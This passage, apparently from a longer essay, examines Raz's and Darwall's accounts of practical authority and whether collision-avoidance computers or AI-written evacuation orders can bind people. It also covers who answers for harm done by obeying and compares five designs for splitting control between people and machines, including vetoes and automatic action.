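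### Darwall's financial adviser

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, objects that doing better by following someone's instructions does not give that person authority. In an example that McBride (2011) quotes in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, Darwall has reasons to save for retirement and would serve them better by simply following a financial expert's directives. The expert has no standing to demand that he invest, and he owes her no obedience, yet Raz's thesis seems to make her an authority over him.

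Raz replied that the adviser has authority over what Darwall should believe, not over what he should do. Once she has told him which fund is best, and he believes her, she no longer knows better than he does, so the normal justification thesis doesn't apply. McBride sets out two principles behind this reply. The first is that an instruction doesn't bind if, once it is given, both sides know equally well what to do. The second is that an instruction binds only if the person receiving it can know that the person giving it knew better.

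Coordination is different because the right action can depend on the instruction itself. Drivers have no reason to prefer one side of the road until a legislator chooses one. A forecast that the sea will rise fifteen feet informs a coastal family's own decision, but an order for Zone A to leave today and Zone B tomorrow can bind them, since leaving tomorrow is right for Zone B partly because officials told Zone A to go first. Similarly, climbing can be right for one aircrew partly because another has been told to descend.

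The reply is less convincing when experts can't pass on what they know. If a fire service says only "Leave now", a resident who believes the, instruction learns that she should leave, but if she then finds smoke on the stairs, she can't tell whether she still should. The service still knows better than she does, so on Raz's account its next instruction might bind her even if nobody else is on the stairs.

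Darwall also argues, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), that Raz supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. An offer of money may give someone a reason to hold a belief without being evidence that it is true. Likewise, good results may give someone a reason to treat another person as if he had authority without actually giving him any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that, for Raz, a duty is just a reason that applies whatever one happens to want and that displaces competing reasons, so if the reason to follow a directive meets that description, there is a real duty to follow it.

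Darwall still seems right that better results do not make a person answerable to whoever gave the instruction, but that person may be answerable to someone else. A pilot who descends against a command to climb wrongs the people in the other aircraft, not the computer and perhaps not even the regulator. Darwall's theory allows for this, since it treats people as ultimately accountable to one another. An evacuation order can therefore bind a driver because of what she owes the families behind her on the road, even if she owes the county nothing.

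### Can a machine have authority?

The central comparison in Raz's thesis does not seem to require that the authority have a mind. If pilots avoid collisions better by following a computer than by using their own judgment, the argument for obeying it looks the same as the argument for obeying a human controller.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and legal authority, takes two practical requirements from Raz. An authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify them without weighing the reasons for and against them. A collision-avoidance computer meets both requirements when it announces "Climb". The paper adds a third, that an authority must be able to issue directives at all, and it is less obvious that a recorded voice triggered by a calculation does that.

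The philosopher David Enoch's account is stricter still. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that an authority must intend to give someone a reason to act, and must also intend her to recognise that intention. The collision-avoidance computer presumably intends nothing, so on this view it has no authority of its own.

An automated system doesn't need intentions for its commands to have authority, because people can give them that authority. International rules require pilots to follow the computer, and its command specifies what they must do in a particular situation, much as a red light specifies when traffic law requires drivers to stop.

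The analogy is weaker for a system that composes new instructions. Engineers chose every command in a collision-avoidance computer years in advance. If a county lets an AI system write evacuation messages, the county has decided to rely on the system, but perhaps nobody has decided that Maple Street residents should go north. The county's decision can still give residents a duty to follow the message, provided that the county has limited what the system may order and that residents have some way to know the system is reliable for this kind of message.

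Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) explains why good results would not be enough. People affected by power have an interest in what the powerful decided, how they decided it, and whether they had the authority to do so. An accurate evacuation order from a system that nobody had authorised would lack that authority. Residents should still leave, because the message is good evidence that a fire is coming, but they would be acting on expert advice rather than obeying an authority.

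### Who answers for harm done by obeying?

If people ought to follow a directive without reweighing the reasons for it, it would be unfair to blame them for a mistake they could have found only by reweighing. They are responsible for obeying only if the mistake was clear, their training allowed them to recognise it, and their superiors would have let them act. The teenage counsellors at Camp Mystic could hardly be blamed for following the camp's flood instruction.

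Whoever made the guidance binding then bears most of the responsibility. Nathan Adams, whose view the encyclopedia discusses, argues that an authority has standing to issue directives only if it is sufficiently trustworthy and recognises the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. An agency that orders people to stay and later says they should have used their common sense does not meet this condition.

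A machine can't compensate anybody or be ashamed of what it did, so people have to answer for it, and which people depends on what went wrong. The manufacturer should answer for a software fault, the operator for selecting the wrong area on a map, and the regulator for requiring obedience to a system it had not properly tested. If a dispatcher in California orders driverless taxis out of the wrong street, the dispatcher's agency should answer for the mistake. The taxi company, which could not question the order, should answer only for how its cars carried it out. These are claims about fairness, and a court may divide liability differently.

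Vague guidance makes it easy for everyone to avoid blame. Afterwards, the centre can say it only gave advice, and the people at the scene can say they did as they were told. Stating beforehand whether an instruction is binding at least settles who has to explain the result.

### Five ways to divide authority

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes three increasing degrees of control over something a person and a machine share, such as an aircraft's stabiliser. Access lets either use it when it is free, pre-emptability lets one take it from the other, and a control guarantee means the one in control can't lose it to the other. These distinctions and the test help in choosing among five designs.

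| Design | Values that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | c is low or unknown, d is well above f, and a bad override harms mainly the person who makes it | A warning to get ready for a possible evacuation |
| Order with a stated reason and expiry | c is high now but likely to fall, and H includes serious harm to others | A road closure because of fallen power lines, which lapses at 4 p.m. unless renewed |
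| Order with a local veto | G is large, and a clear sign keeps f very low | A pilot's right to refuse a climb that would stall the aircraft |
| Automatic action with a veto | c is high, f is high because people react too slowly, and a false activation is survivable | Automatic recovery of a diving fighter jet |
| Automatic action without a veto | c is extremely high, there is no time for a useful veto, and H is very large | Two collision-avoidance computers agreeing which aircraft will climb |

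Advice works only if people treat it as advice. If they follow it automatically, as the volunteers in Georgia followed the robot, d is zero and the centre has in effect given an order without taking responsibility for it.

A stated reason lets people recognise when an order doesn't cover their situation. If residents are told "Stay in your flat, because the walls will contain the fire", one who sees flames passing her window can tell that the reason no longer holds. This should raise d more than f. An expiry time makes somebody at the centre look at the facts again. The order should expire before c is likely to drop below the break-even point, which took about 19 minutes in the earlier example. But the centre may be overwhelmed just when the order runs out, so the message has to include instructions for what to do if people hear nothing more.

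With a local veto, a person may refuse a binding order on specified grounds and should report the refusal. The centre can use these reports to check whether its guidance is still good. With the original values of d and f, 125 people in 1,000 will override when c is 95%, 250 when it is 70%, and 550 when it has fallen to 10%. By counting refusals, the centre could notice the rise long before it understands the cause. It should allow for neighbours copying one another, which can make one person's error look like independent evidence from fifty people.

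Automatic action helps most when f is high for reasons other than disagreement. If people fail to follow good guidance in 95 cases, and in 80 of those they have frozen, blacked out or run out of time, a system that acts unless vetoed can carry out the guidance in those 80 and still let people refuse it in the other 15. Inagaki's case for letting a computer abort a take-off depends on such delays. But people must now notice and stop a wrong action, so a false activation has to be survivable long enough for them to do so.

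A person who vetoes an automatic action should also keep control until she gives it back. Tessier and Dehais warn that when each side can override the other, they can take control from each other indefinitely. MCAS and the Lion Air pilots did roughly this with the stabiliser. Tessier and Dehais also describe flight-simulator experiments in which operators in conflict with an automated system gave nearly all their attention to the conflict and missed critical alarms.

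Removing the veto is hardest to justify because it prevents a person from taking over even when she can see that the machine is behaving wrongly. Sometimes, though, a veto would defeat the system's purpose. For example, two aircraft's collision-avoidance computers could not coordinate safely if one crew could reverse their agreement after the other aircraft had begun to descend. A system that people cannot veto should control only a narrow choice, and only briefly. There should also be a way to correct it outside the emergency. A regulator can ground a fleet, or a manufacturer can fix its software, even if nobody on board could have intervened in time.
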